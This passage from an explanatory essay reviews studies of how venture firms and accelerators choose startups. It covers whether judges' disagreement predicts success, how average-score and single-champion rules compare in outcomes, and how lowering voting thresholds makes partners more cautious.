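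Gius's explanation is that an idea everyone likes can't give a startup a lasting advantage, because competitors will like it too and copy it. Airbnb is his main example. The investor Fred Wilson turned it down because he couldn't imagine air mattresses on living room floors replacing hotel rooms, while Paul Graham, the founder of the accelerator Y Combinator, was enthusiastic. If everybody had agreed with Graham, hotel companies would probably have responded sooner.

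This explanation implies that disagreement should matter mostly for unusual ideas. Gius measured how unusual each idea was by using a language model to compare the startup's short description with all the others. Judges disagreed slightly more about unusual startups. Disagreement predicted revenue, Crunchbase rank and the forecast chance of a sale or listing among the more unusual half of startups, but none of these among the more ordinary half. It did predict how much money ordinary startups raised, and Gius suspects that venture firms with champion rules were funding any startup that had one strong supporter. He therefore warns against using the rule for every kind of startup.

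Startups that divided the judges were no more likely to go out of business. This suggests that risk doesn't explain why they succeeded more often, since riskier startups would also fail more often. The evidence is weaker because Gius could find only 40% of the startups on Crunchbase and 28% on PitchBook, and a startup that closed quickly and quietly is less likely to be on either.

Gius also checked whether disagreement was simply a sign that a startup was excellent in one respect and poor in others, as the champion model would predict. Disagreement still predicted success after he controlled for how uneven a startup's scores were, and startups with uneven scores didn't clearly do better on any measure. This counts somewhat against the model, although a seven-point scale may be too short to show an exceptional quality.

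### Disagreement and noise

For ordinary ideas, Gius's results fit the view that disagreement is mostly noise. A judge who dislikes a food delivery company may be tired or careless, or may have had a bad experience with a similar one. For unusual ideas, some of the disagreement that a noise audit would count as pattern noise carries information about the startup. But a wide spread of scores doesn't show which judge is right, and most startups that divide the judges won't be as successful as Airbnb.

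A startup that happens to draw the strictest judge and the most generous one will also look controversial, whatever its merits, so an accelerator should correct for each judge's usual generosity before interpreting the disagreement. Judges can also disagree because founders explain themselves badly. Disagreement about the same startup fell by about 20% between early and final rounds, even in competitions where all the judges changed. Gius thinks this was mainly because founders used the judges' feedback to make their applications clearer.

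Judges who were former founders gave scores about 7% further from their colleagues' scores than other judges did, so a startup can look more controversial only because its panel had more founders. Judges disagreed most about business models and least about teams, so an accelerator that scores mainly the team may see less of the disagreement that Gius found useful.

This information is lost if the judges talk before submitting their scores. Suppose five judges privately give a startup 7, 6, 4, 2 and 2, then discuss it and settle on 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The average is 4.2 both times, but the standard deviation has fallen from 2.3 to 0.4, and a startup that one judge loved now appears to have no strong supporter. Scores narrowed similarly on the grant panels that Pier and colleagues filmed. An organisation that wants to use disagreement as a signal, or to identify a startup's champions, has to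 collect the scores before the meeting.

### The two rules at one accelerator

The accelerator that Fitzgerald and Ray studied chose startups by their average score after the second group interview. To see what a champion rule would have done, Fitzgerald and Ray ranked the same startups by the highest score any one judge had given. The champion rule would have dropped 48 of the 120 startups the accelerator admitted and taken 63 that it rejected.

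The table compares the 48 with the 63, converting the paper's logarithmic results as before.

| Outcome | Startups picked only by the average rule, compared with those picked only by the champion rule | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Out of business | 11 percentage points less likely | 1 to 21 points less likely |
| Later funding rounds | 0.4 more, for a startup that would otherwise have had one | 0.1 fewer to 1.1 more |
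| Later funding | $20,000 more, for a startup that would otherwise have raised $1 million | $20,000 less to $60,000 more |
| Latest known valuation | 32% lower | 54% lower to 2% higher |

The average rule led to fewer failures and the champion rule led to startups that became more valuable, roughly as supporters of each would expect. Fitzgerald and Ray suggest that an established fund can afford the champion rule's extra failures, while a new one may need a steadier record before it can raise more money.

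As in the comparison of solo and group scores, only the startups that the firm admitted got its money and training, so the average rule could be worse at avoiding failures than it looks. This objection is weaker for the valuation result, because startups with champions were worth more even without the firm's help.

But that result covers only 79 of the 111 startups, and those without a known later valuation probably include many of the failures. If the champion rule picks more failures, leaving them out makes the rule look better. The comparison also provides little evidence about superstars. Using logarithms keeps one huge company from dominating the result, which is sensible in a small sample, but an investor's profits may depend on that company. If one startup in 100 becomes a superstar, a sample of 79 would contain fewer than one on average.

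### How people vote when one vote is enough

Fitzgerald and Ray's calculation assumes that the judges would have given the same scores under a different rule. Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* describes how this assumption can fail, using the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson as an example. The firm noticed that its committee often gave too few yes votes to promising startups, some of which later succeeded. It changed the rule so that a single yes was enough, expecting to make many more investments. Committee members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted.

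One firm's experience could have many causes, so Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments. Participants played partners in a venture firm and voted on nine startups, using short profiles based on real companies that had graduated from Y Combinator. In the first experiment, 140 MBA students voted in teams without talking. They knew their team would gain two points for investing in a company that had succeeded and lose one for investing in one that had failed. The average student voted for 2.86 of the nine startups when one yes vote was enough to invest, and for 3.89 when the team needed two.

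In a second experiment with 351 people, mostly working professionals, the averages were 3.74 with a threshold of one vote, 4.22 with two and 4.65 with three. The effect also appeared in teams of three and six, and when participants could abstain.

People vote yes less often when fewer votes are needed to invest, which cancels part of the effect of lowering the threshold. If a team's five members voted independently at the rates in the first experiment, a threshold of two votes would lead it to invest in about 72% of the startups. Lowering the threshold to one would raise that to 94% if nobody changed their votes, but to only 85% at the lower voting rate the students showed. Their caution therefore cancels about two fifths of the increase. Real votes aren't independent, because some startups appeal to everyone, but the calculation shows why a firm could relax its rule and see less change than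 it expected.

Piezunka and Schilke think people reason, much as the partners in the champion model do, that if theirs is the only yes vote, everyone else has seen the same startup and said no. In one experiment where a single vote was enough to fund a startup, the researchers asked some participants to write about a case in which their vote alone had caused the investment. These participants then voted for 3.45 startups on average, compared with 3.84 for those who had written about something else.

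This caution may be a good thing. In Malenko's model, the champion rule works because partners demand more before they vote yes, and a firm whose partners kept voting as freely as before would fill its portfolio with weak startups. But the benefit depends on whether partners give up the weak deals or the unusual ones. A partner who thinks a startup is extraordinary but worries about being alone in that view may drop a deal the rule was meant to save. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because a success earned only twice what a failure cost. At seed stage, a success can return more than 100 times the stake, so partners have much more reason to be bold.

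In an experiment with 623 people, the effect of the threshold was clear in groups that voted without discussion, but weaker and much less certain in groups that talked first. Partners who have heard their colleagues' reasons have less need to guess what several no votes would mean.

Scores can probably change with the rule, just as votes do. The judges at Fitzgerald and Ray's accelerator knew that the firm would average their scores, so a judge could give a startup 95 out of 100 without committing the firm to anything. If she had known that her 95 alone would put the startup in the portfolio, she might have given it an 80 or asked the founders harder questions. An accelerator can quickly recalculate its old scores under a champion rule, but to find out how the rule would work in practice, it would have to let some judges choose a startup on their own.
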